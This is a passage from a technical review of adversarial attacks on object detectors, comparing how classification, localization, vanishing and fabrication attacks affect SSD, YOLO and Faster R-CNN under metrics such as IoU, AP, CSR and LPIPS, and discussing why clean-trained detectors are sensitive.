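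The baseline for average IoU is also well above zero. If the localization output for a candidate were four zeros, the predicted box would be the prior box itself, which the selection rule requires to have an IoU above 0.5. An average below 0.5 therefore means that the predicted boxes are, on average, worse than the uncorrected prior boxes.

The real baseline is somewhat higher than 0.5, since the prior boxes exceed the threshold by varying amounts. The 17 prior boxes for the centred object have an average IoU of 0.56. If an attack lowered the average over those 17 candidates to 0.56, as it does for the four in the table, the detector's corrections would yield no average improvement over the prior boxes. By this standard, a fall from 0.82 to 0.56 is a loss of all the detector's localization ability, even though IoU drops by only about a third.

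### Why the measurement comes before NMS

Zhang and Wang score the outputs before NMS to "better reflect the raw performance". Their experiment depends on this choice because NMS uses class scores to decide which boxes to keep.

No two clean boxes in the example are more than 15 pixels apart, so every pair has an IoU of at least 0.74. This is above SSD's NMS threshold of 0.45, so only the box with the highest horse score survives. If that box is 5 pixels off, the final detection has an IoU of 0.90. Suppose a classification attack raises the horse score of the fourth box, which is 20 pixels off, until it ranks first. NMS then keeps that box instead, and the final IoU drops to 0.67. Measuring IoU after NMS would suggest that the attack had damaged localization, even though no predicted box had moved and the average IoU over the four candidates was still 0.82.

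Box errors can also look like classification errors. Suppose an attack shifts the boxes as in the table but leaves all their horse scores high, with the first box scoring highest. NMS deletes the second and third boxes as duplicates of the first. The fourth is now 40 pixels from the first, with an IoU of 0.43, so NMS keeps it and the detector reports a second horse.

Zhang and Wang say the tasks affect each other in two places, the base network they share and NMS. They score the outputs before NMS, so any damage that passes from one task to the other must come through the shared network.

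### What the one-step attacks did

Zhang and Wang computed the candidate scores for a standard detector on clean images, under a classification attack and under a localization attack. Each attack took one PGD step with a budget of 8. Both attacks lowered accuracy and average IoU, so each also harmed the task it did not target. Zhang and Wang call this cross-task attack transfer and cite it as one reason attacks such as DAG, which use only a classification loss, work so well against detectors.

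The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The scores appear only as bars in a chart, without printed values, and Baidu's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for adversarially robust object detection*, describes the same experiment without giving the values either. The chart's accuracy axis starts at 0 but its IoU axis starts at 0.5, so a given change in IoU looks larger than the same change in accuracy. The IoU axis's starting point also suggests that average IoU stayed above 0.5 in all three conditions.

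The experiment did not test random noise of the same size, so any change of 8 grey levels could have caused some of the fall. That share is probably small, because random noise usually does far less damage than a perturbation computed from the gradient.

In the formulas in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), only the classification loss includes background boxes. A classification attack can therefore raise its loss partly by creating false detections on background. Neither candidate accuracy nor candidate IoU counts these detections, so candidate accuracy may understate the attack's effect.

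### What one step can and cannot show

A one-step attack can prove that harmful perturbations exist, which is enough to support Zhang and Wang's main claim that an image altered to raise one task's loss can also damage the other task. If a single step lowers average IoU by some amount, the worst perturbation within the same budget must lower it by at least that much.

A one-step attack can't show the full damage. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that only appear to work, calls iterative white-box attacks "strictly stronger" than single-step ones. The standard detector's mAP fell as Zhang and Wang added steps, which is consistent with this. Baidu gives the step counts as 1, 10, 20 and 50. The candidate scores would probably fall further with more steps too, at least for the task under attack.

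The score for the task not under attack is harder to predict. Each step of a classification attack follows the gradient of the classification loss alone, and many steps could make the boxes much worse than one step does, or only slightly worse. The mAP results can't show which happens, because wrong labels alone can bring mAP to zero even if every box is perfect. Finding out would require computing accuracy and IoU on the foreground candidates at 10, 20 and 50 steps.

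One-step scores are also a poor way to compare a standard detector with a robust one. A single-step attack treats the loss as linear over the whole step. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that this approximation can become unreliable when a network trains on single-step attacks. At a budget of 8, the network's average loss was much higher under PGD than under FGSM. Zhang and Wang train their robust detectors with single-step attacks, so one-step candidate scores could overstate how robust those detectors are. This experiment avoids the problem because its detector was trained only on clean images.

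### Whether the damage crosses tasks elsewhere

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found transfer between tasks that are further apart than predicting labels and boxes. It tested perturbations aimed at object detection or at instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. The perturbations could transfer to models performing the other task when both models had the same base network, and some also transferred between the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of ResNet. The effects varied considerably from one model to another.

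The results in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) are harder to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's. Besides classification and localization, YOLOv4 has a third output, objectness, which estimates the probability that a box contains any object. Choi and Tian attacked the loss for each output separately, using ten steps and a budget of 8. On the KITTI driving images, where the detector's clean mAP was 80.10, attacking the classification loss lowered mAP by 9.59 points, attacking the localization loss lowered it by 10.66, and attacking the objectness loss lowered it by 55.83. Choi and Tian measured only mAP, but it would have fallen by much more than ten points if either the classification or the localization attack had badly damaged both labels and boxes.

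Choi and Tian also plotted perturbed versions of one KITTI image, using a method that places similar images close together. The versions made with the classification loss and those made with the localization loss formed separate groups. They conclude that an attack on one loss is unlikely to harm both tasks, although they add that more samples might include some that do.

Part of the disagreement arises because "classification loss" means different things in the two detectors. In SSD, background is one of the classes, so a classification attack can make the detector stop reporting an object. In YOLOv4, the objectness score separates objects from background, and the classification loss covers only the choice among object classes (three in this KITTI test). SSD's classification attack therefore corresponds to YOLOv4's classification and objectness attacks combined. Choi and Tian suggest that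 attacking objectness does so much damage because the other two outputs depend heavily on it.

That doesn't explain why the localization attack was so mild, and there is reason to doubt that it was as strong as possible. Ten steps lowered mAP by 10.66 points for localization and 9.59 for classification, close to the 10.44 and 9.65 points from a single step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats a single-step attack that beats an iterative one as a sign that the iterative attack got stuck. The sign is less clear here, since an attack might keep raising its loss without lowering mAP, but these results are only weak evidence that YOLOv4 withstands single-task attacks.

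The damage also stayed mostly within one task in a patch attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a pilot experiment that optimized a patch only to reduce IoU. The patch lowered IoU to about 0.6, but the confidence score stayed high enough for the detector to keep reporting the object, even when the attack had to fool only one image. This result and Zhang and Wang's can both be right, because a patch changes one region of the image while their attacks change every pixel.

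An attacker can also degrade a chosen task while preserving the others. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats this as a constrained optimization problem for networks that perform several tasks from shared features. The attack adjusts the weights of the task losses as it runs. It succeeded on NYUv2 (indoor scenes) and Cityscapes (street scenes), even against adversarially trained networks. These results show that two tasks sharing a base network don't have to fail together, although the networks tested weren't object detectors with label and box outputs.

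## What do the candidate scores miss that average precision shows?

Accuracy and average IoU on the foreground candidates distinguish wrong labels from badly placed boxes, but they cover very few of a detector's predictions. For the 100 by 100 pixel object in the centre of the image, SSD has 17 candidates and 8,715 other predictions. An attack could turn many of the others into confident "horse" predictions without changing either score. The two scores also don't measure how the detector ranks its boxes or how NMS filters them. Average precision (AP) depends on all of this, although it has gaps too.

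### Invented boxes and the ranking

Suppose a test set contains one horse, and a detector finds it with a confidence of 0.90 and reports no other horses, so AP is 1. An attack then makes the detector report ten more horses in patches of grass and sky, each with a confidence of 0.95. They are far enough apart that NMS keeps them all, and the real horse drops to eleventh place. Precision is 0 for the first ten boxes and 1/11 at the eleventh, where recall reaches 1, so AP falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The predictions for the horse's own candidates don't change, and neither do the two candidate scores.

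If $k$ of the ten false boxes score higher than the correct horse box, AP is $1/(k+1)$, so a single one halves it. If all ten score lower, AP stays at 1, even though the detector still reports eleven horses.

AP pools the boxes of a class across the whole test set, so how much a false box lowers AP also depends on how many real objects there are. If the test set had 100 horses and the detector found them all, ten false boxes at the top of the ranking would lower AP only to 100/110, or 0.91. An attack that added ten such boxes for every horse would bring it back down to 1/11.

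Candidate accuracy can also reveal a serious failure that AP misses, because AP depends on the order of the confidence scores and not their size. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.20 for every candidate and raises "background" to 0.80. SSD keeps boxes that score above 0.01, so AP is still 1 as long as no false box outranks a real horse. Candidate accuracy drops to 0, since background is now the most probable class for every candidate. A system that reports only boxes above 0.25, the YOLO default, would report no horses.

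### Boxes that drift

AP50 also misses box errors that stay within its threshold. If the predicted boxes for a 100 by 100 pixel horse are all the right size but 5 pixels too far right, their IoU is 0.90. If an attack moves them to 30 pixels off, average IoU falls to 70/130, or 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 that the uncorrected prior boxes average for a centred object of this size. AP50 remains 1 because every box still has an IoU above 0.5. Shifting the boxes another four pixels would lower average IoU only to 0.49, but AP50 would fall to 0.

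A stricter threshold removes much of this problem. COCO's main score uses ten thresholds. The clean boxes pass nine of them and the shifted boxes pass one, so the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

Li and colleagues report scores at two thresholds for detectors that they trained on adversarial images. The drift is easier to see in these robust detectors than in standard ones, whose scores are close to zero at both thresholds. AP75 is AP with the IoU threshold set at 0.75. Under a localization attack with a budget of 4 on COCO, the detectors scored:

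| Robust detector | AP50, clean | AP50, attacked | AP75, clean | AP75, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 40.5 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 28.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 43.8 | 33.4 | 25.0 |

Faster R-CNN lost 18% of its AP50 but 46% of its AP75. Many of its boxes must have moved far enough to miss the stricter overlap threshold while still meeting the looser one. The other two detectors lost less, but for each, the percentage drop in AP75 was also more than twice the drop in AP50.

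### Which errors the attacks cause

Li and colleagues also broke down the errors of these three kinds of detector with COCO's analysis tool. The tool starts from the precision-recall curve at a threshold of 0.75 and relaxes the scoring in steps. It lowers the threshold to 0.5, then removes false detections caused by poor placement, confusion with similar classes, confusion with other classes, and background, in that order. The area that each step adds under the curve is the size of that error. The area still missing at the end comes from objects the detector failed to find.

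Under a classification attack with a budget of 4, the increase in errors for all three detectors came mainly from missed objects and from background mistaken for objects. These appear to have been the robust versions, because this part of the study uses adversarially trained detectors unless otherwise noted, and no exception is noted for the error breakdown. The finding therefore describes the errors that remain after robust training. The standard versions may make a different mix of errors, since their AP50 under the same attack was at most 1.4, compared with 25.2 to 27.7 for the robust versions.

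The candidate scores can reflect only one of the two main errors that Li and colleagues found. The scores leave out background errors, in which the detector invents a box where there is no object. The other error, a missed object, lowers candidate accuracy if "background" has become the most probable class for the object's candidates.

The share of lost AP that the tool assigns to each type of error depends on the order in which it corrects them. If the earlier example had a second horse that the detector missed completely, and ten invented boxes still outranked the first horse, AP would be 0.5 × 1/11, or 0.05. Removing the invented boxes first would raise AP to 0.50, so these background errors would account for 0.45 of the loss and the missed horse for the remaining 0.50. Dropping the missed horse from the ground truth first would raise AP only to 0.09, so the missed horse would account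 for less than 0.05 and the background errors for 0.91. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that both types of error are large, but not that one is larger than the other.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) list several tools that summarize a detector's errors, including COCO's, and find that none has all the properties they want. Their toolbox, *TIDE*, sorts errors into six types: a wrong class, a poorly placed box, both at once, a duplicate detection, background detected as an object, and a missed object.

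TIDE's error labels describe a detector's final output, so they can mislead about what caused an error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that most of what TIDE labels as localization errors come from failures in the classification part of the detector. This can happen when a detector predicts a well-placed box for an object but scores it as background, so that only a badly placed box survives. Candidate scores help identify this cause because they cover the well-placed box even though it never reached the output.

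### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

An attacker can also choose which error to cause. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built three attacks that use the same small gradient steps but aim for different outputs. The vanishing attack lowers the detector's training loss for an empty list of objects, which pushes the detector toward reporting none. The mislabelling attack lowers the loss for the original boxes with wrong labels. The fabrication attack raises the loss for the detector's clean output, which makes the detector return many false objects.

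With a perturbation budget of about 8 and ten steps, these attacks reduced mAP on the VOC 2007 test set. SSD300 and SSD512 take images 300 and 512 pixels wide.

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second most probable class | Mislabelling, least probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
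| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |

The numbers are similar, but the outputs differ greatly. On a photograph of a person riding a bicycle, SSD300 reported nothing under the vanishing attack and many loose boxes under the fabrication attack. Under one mislabelling attack it reported a dog on a horse, and under the other it reported two buses, all with at least 95% confidence. mAP reflects all of these failures but does not show which one occurred.

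Winter and colleagues report a fabrication score for YOLOv3 that is more than 35 points higher than the one in the table, although their clean score is lower. The two set-ups must have differed, so a detector's score under a named attack depends partly on the set-up.

Chow and colleagues explain that vanishing mainly lowers recall, while fabrication and mislabelling lower precision. Mislabelling also lowers recall in the object's true class. The candidate scores would respond to the three attacks differently:

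- Vanishing lowers SSD's candidate accuracy, but average IoU may barely change, since the detector still computes a box for every candidate and merely scores it as background. YOLOv3, like YOLOv4, has a separate objectness output, so an accuracy based only on class labels could miss the attack entirely.
- Fabrication can leave both candidate scores intact if it affects only the background.
- Mislabelling lowers accuracy and leaves average IoU nearly unchanged, as long as the boxes stay where they were.

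### Attack success rates

A success rate measures whether an attack achieved its own goal. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, define one for each of the three attacks. Let $\hat O(x)$ be the detector's final list of objects for a clean image $x$, $\hat O(x')$ its list for the attacked version, $N$ the total number of objects it reports on the clean images, and $t$ an IoU threshold. The success rate for vanishing is

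$$\mathrm{ASR}_{van}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o\in\hat O(x)}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{no } o'\in\hat O(x')\text{ has } \mathrm{IoU}(o,o')\ge t\big]$$

The rate for mislabelling replaces the condition in brackets. It counts an object if some attacked box overlaps it by at least $t$ and has the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. The rate for fabrication is the share of images on which the detector reports more objects than before:

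$$\mathrm{ASR}_{fab}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat O(x')|>|\hat O(x)|\,\big]$$

Suppose a detector finds a horse and its rider in the clean image. Under attack, it misses the horse, labels the rider "dog" as the attacker intended, and detects ten false objects elsewhere. The vanishing rate is 1/2, the mislabelling rate is 1/2, and the fabrication rate is 1.

The fabrication rate is the crudest of the three. One extra box counts as much as a thousand, and an attack that removes five real objects and adds five false ones scores 0. All three rates compare the attacked output with the detector's own clean output instead of the ground truth. If the detector detects a horse that isn't there and the attack removes it, this counts as a success under the vanishing rate, even though the output has improved.

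Success rates are even harder to compare across studies than mAP. Winter and colleagues point out that the evaluation of EBAD, a mislabelling attack, counts an image as a success when the target label appears on the chosen object with an IoU above 0.3. The evaluation of ASC, an attack that makes objects vanish, requires an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies with the detector. For fabrication, some studies report the share of all detections that are false, which would be 10/11 in the example with one horse and ten invented boxes.

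### Separating the two tasks in the final output

Winter and colleagues wanted measures that would apply to attacks with any goal. Besides mAP, their benchmark uses average precision with all classes merged ($\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$) and the classification success ratio (CSR), which is the share of all real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. All three use an IoU threshold of 0.5. To compute CSR, they check the label of the most confident detection that sufficiently overlaps each real object.

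CSR is described as independent of localization failures, but its denominator includes objects that the detector never found. With 100 objects, an attack that hides 50 and leaves the rest correctly labelled gives a CSR of 0.5, and so does an attack that hides none and mislabels 50. Without false detections, $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ would be 0.5 for the first attack and 1 for the second, so it distinguishes them. Dividing the number of correctly labelled objects by the number found, instead of by the total, would better isolate the labelling errors.

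Even so, the two scores together show differences that are not apparent from the attacks' names. EBAD and CAA are both mislabelling attacks, but at a strength setting of 30, CAA lowered YOLOv3's $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ by 52.1%, compared with 19.5% for EBAD. Winter and colleagues attribute the difference to false detections, which CAA can cause because it alters the context around objects. PhantomSponges lowered $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ by only 10.1% and CSR by 11.4%.

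The benchmark doesn't include a dedicated vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code.

### The price of a perturbation

A fall in any of these scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack changed the image. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures this by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and it equals 1 when they are identical. Chow and colleagues compared four attacks on Faster R-CNN, which had an mAP of 67.37 on clean VOC images. One of the attacks, UEA, uses a separate trained network to generate its perturbations.

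| Attack | mAP | Largest pixel change (grey levels) | SSIM | Total time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 8 | 0.862 | 1.68 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 6 | 0.999 | 7.99 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 21 | 0.994 | 4.04 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 87 | 0.652 | 0.17 |

RAP's largest pixel change is more than twice TOG's, but its images are closer to the originals by SSIM. RAP changes about half of the pixels, while TOG changes nearly all of them. The perturbation budget limits only the largest change, so comparing the two attacks by budget would wrongly suggest that RAP distorts the images more.

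Winter and colleagues found the same problem and recommend a measure called LPIPS, which is the distance between the features that AlexNet, an image classification network, extracts from the clean and attacked images. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in their benchmark, at 7 grey levels, but its LPIPS on YOLOv3 was 0.19, well above the 0.11 of EBAD at a budget of 10. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured OSFD's maximum change before resizing its images back to their original dimensions and LPIPS afterwards. The Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked images followed LPIPS more closely than the maximum change did.

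The researchers judged by eye that perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly visible and that those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. They call this observation purely empirical. Individual images can also differ widely from the average. CAA at a strength of 30, for example, had a mean LPIPS of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, in this case AlexNet. A perturbation designed to distort another network's features might distort AlexNet's as well, and so score as more visible than it looks to a person.

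### Choosing a measure

The table shows the main measures for a single 100 by 100 pixel horse. On the clean image, every candidate has the right label and a box that is 5 pixels off. Each row changes one thing from this clean case.

| What the attack does | AP50 | $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ | CSR | Candidate accuracy | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
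| Adds ten higher-ranked false horses | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Makes the horse vanish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Relabels the horse as a cow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Moves the boxes to 30 pixels off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Moves the boxes to 40 pixels off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

mAP is the best single measure of how much an attack degrades a detector's output, and the robustness gap should rest on it. Reporting it at several IoU thresholds also exposes boxes that drift. If the question is whether the detector invents objects or mislabels real ones, $\mathrm{AP}_{loc}$ and CSR are more informative. Neither can distinguish a vanished horse from one whose box has moved too far, but the candidate scores can.

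For a system already in use, the relevant numbers are how many real objects it misses and how many false ones it reports at the confidence threshold it uses. Success rates come closest to measuring these errors because they use the final detections, though counting the errors against the ground truth would be better.

Zhang and Wang wanted to know whether an attack on one task also damages the other inside the network, and accuracy and average IoU on the foreground candidates are good measures of that. To compare standard and robust detectors, they used mAP, which is informative only if the attack is strong enough.

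## Why does training on clean images leave a detector so sensitive?

A standard detector's training objective includes the loss at each clean image, but not how steeply the loss rises around it. Because an attacker can change hundreds of thousands of pixel values, even a slight slope for each one is enough for small changes to add up to a large increase in loss.

### How small changes add up

Let $g=\nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its entry $g_i$ is the rise in the loss per grey level added to the $i$-th pixel value. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

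$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker chooses each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The best choice is $\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, so each pixel value adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big]\approx\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|$$

FGSM changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the gradient's entries have an average absolute value of $m$ across $n$ pixel values, the loss rises by $\epsilon mn$ to first order, the same product that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for linear models. The limit $\epsilon$ doesn't shrink as the image grows, so the loss rises more in images with more pixel values at the same $\epsilon$ and $m$. *LipSSD* reduces this sensitivity directly by limiting how fast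 a detector's output can change.

Suppose a detector gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for one candidate, a loss of 0.11. Lowering the probability to 0.1 raises the loss by about 2.2, to 2.30. A 300 by 300 colour image has 270,000 pixel values. If each can change by up to 8, gradient entries with an average size of about one millionth are enough to produce that increase, even though changing a single pixel value by 8 at that slope raises the loss by only 0.000008. An SSD prediction may depend on only part of the image. Fewer entries would then contribute, and their average size would have to be larger, about nine millionths for a region of 100 by 100 pixels.

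Random noise of the same size does far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the typical change in the loss is $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. If the gradient's entries are all the same size, this is smaller than the attack's effect by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 520, so the noise changes the loss by around 0.004 while the attack adds 2.2. Real gradients are less even, which makes the factor smaller. It would be 52 if 1% of the entries made up the whole gradient. This cancellation explains why adversarial perturbations were almost harmless once Xie and colleagues had shuffled them.

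It also explains why adding noise to the training images doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. It still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained without noise.

The first-order formula can be badly wrong for confident predictions. With two classes, let $s$ be the raw score of the true class minus that of the other. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which is nearly flat when $s$ is large. When the true class has a probability of 0.99, $s$ is 4.6. An attack that lowers $s$ by 10 then raises the loss by 5.4, but the formula gives only 0.1. Applying the formula to $s$ instead of the loss avoids this error, and the best signs for $\delta$ are the same for both.

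*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard networks with random initial weights, the sum of absolute gradient entries grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. The sum grows more slowly than $n$ because the individual entries shrink as the image gets larger. SSD's input has 88 times as many values as a CIFAR10 image, so the sum would be about nine times as large. The proof covers networks before training, and the paper leaves open whether the theory explains failures in networks whose gradients are masked.

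Comparisons between detectors don't settle whether resolution matters. Li and colleagues found that after standard training, their Faster R-CNN did worse under attack than their lower-resolution SSD, as the theory would predict. But after they trained both on adversarial images, starting from robust base networks, Faster R-CNN did better, scoring 32.2 AP50 under a classification attack compared with 25.2 for SSD. The two detectors also differ in many ways besides resolution.

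### Whether networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Engineers favour nearly linear networks because they are easier to train, so they use layers such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a linear network, the effects of small changes to the input add up without limit.

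The main evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" that deep networks behave almost linearly is that FGSM, an attack that is exact for a linear score, also works on them. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, FGSM caused error rates of 99.9% in a one-layer digit classifier and 89.4% in a deep one. When a digit image was shifted steadily along the FGSM direction, the raw class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. Adversarial images therefore fill broad regions, which helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

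Networks also tend to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a one-layer linear classifier both misclassified an image, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is much less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that an ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the images designed to fool it, which is evidence against the explanation that each network has its own quirks that would average out.

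Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through the space of images crosses from one piece to another. They applied it to small classifiers of digits and CIFAR10 images. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, typically more per unit of distance than a line in a random direction. Along the FGSM line, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average.

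They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along the same kind of line. Robust networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that linearity causes the sensitivity.

The first-order argument still holds in a weaker form despite this objection, because it needs the loss to be steep but not linear. A robust network's loss can be both nearly linear and nearly flat around an image. If the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, the one-step estimate becomes inaccurate, but PGD can still follow the slope.

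Neither study tested detectors, but attacks on detectors suggest that their loss is nonlinear well within a perturbation budget of 8. Zhang and Wang's standard SSD kept losing mAP with more PGD steps, which wouldn't happen if the loss were linear.

### Predictive but fragile features

Attacks succeed because the loss is steep, and the patterns a model learns in training may explain that steepness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

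For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With $\rho$ and $\gamma$ positive, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

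In an invented example, image patches contain 10,000 pixel values each, averaging 101 grey levels for horses and 100 for cows. Individual values vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, so a single value is little help in telling the animals apart. The average over a patch has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and a cut-off at 100.5 would separate the animals with 0.6% errors. If an attacker darkens every value by one grey level, horse patches average 100 and the same cut-off misclassifies 99.4% of them. Random changes of one grey level would typically move the average by only 0.01. Using brightness lowers the loss on clean images, so standard training does not discourage it.

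Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a CIFAR10 image, say of a dog, and perturbed it slightly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They stored the image with the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

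| Training set | CIFAR10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. A possible flaw is that the perturbations also add a little of the target class's visible, robust features, and a follow-up analysis found a small effect of this kind in the random version. The fixed version is stronger evidence because if every dog image is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible dog features will call real dogs cats, yet the classifier trained on this version still reached 43.7% accuracy.

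In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image by starting from an unrelated image and changing it to match the original's features, as computed by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure using a standard network's features, the resulting classifier had almost none. So standard training doesn't always produce a fragile network, and robustness depends heavily on the patterns available in the data.

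Other work disputes what these features are and how much they explain. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a construction whose perturbations contain nothing useful for a new classifier to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

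*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network could respond so strongly to the nose that a faint change there outweighs the evidence from the rest of the dog. If so, a defence that filtered out fragile patterns would also remove useful information about the object.

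This evidence all comes from classifiers. It probably applies to a detector's class scores, which depend on similar features. It is less clear whether box corrections also rely on fragile patterns. One could test this by adapting the relabelling experiment: perturb images until a standard detector's boxes shift, train a new detector on those images with the shifted boxes as labels, and check whether it places boxes correctly on clean images.

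### How much data robustness needs

A network might also be fragile because it was trained on too few images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study this in a simple model with two classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $\theta$ plus noise for one class and $-\theta$ plus noise for the other. The entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $d^{1/4}$. Each number alone is weak evidence of the class, but all $d$ together are strong enough evidence that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%.

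To see why robustness needs more, suppose a linear classifier uses the average of $n$ examples as its weights $w$, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. The noise remaining in each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On clean examples, its effects mostly cancel. Under attack they add up, because the attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$, which is roughly $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ while the noise dominates the weights. The class signal is worth about $d$. The signal can outweigh the attack only if

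$$n\gtrsim\epsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With $d=270{,}000$ and a perturbation budget one quarter the size of a typical entry of $\theta$, this is about 32 examples instead of one, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can succeed with many fewer. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any classifier will be wrong on about half of the attacked inputs.

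How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data distribution, which *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also notes. In a second data model, every number is either $+1$ or $-1$, and a classifier that first rounds each input back to $+1$ or $-1$ needs no extra examples. Digit images resemble this model because they are nearly black and white, but CIFAR10 images don't. On CIFAR10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached about 87% accuracy on clean test images but 47% on attacked ones, about 50 points less than on attacked training images.

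The data argument and the feature argument differ on whether more clean data should make a detector more robust. In Schmidt and colleagues' first model, the averaging classifier becomes robust with enough clean examples, because the noise in its weights disappears. In the brightness example, no number of clean patches would help, because the one-level difference is real. Xie and colleagues found that adding a second year of VOC images didn't make Faster R-CNN more robust. This slightly favours the feature argument, although a much larger increase might have had more effect.

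Li and colleagues apply the data argument to detectors, calling adversarial training "data hungry" and pointing out that detection datasets are usually small. But they take the point from research on classifiers and didn't test how a detector's robustness changes with the number of training images.

### Base networks pre-trained on clean images

For most detectors, engineers first train the base network to classify a large set of clean images, usually ImageNet, and then fine-tune the whole detector on images labeled with bounding boxes. Any fragile features the base network learns from classification could carry over to the detector.

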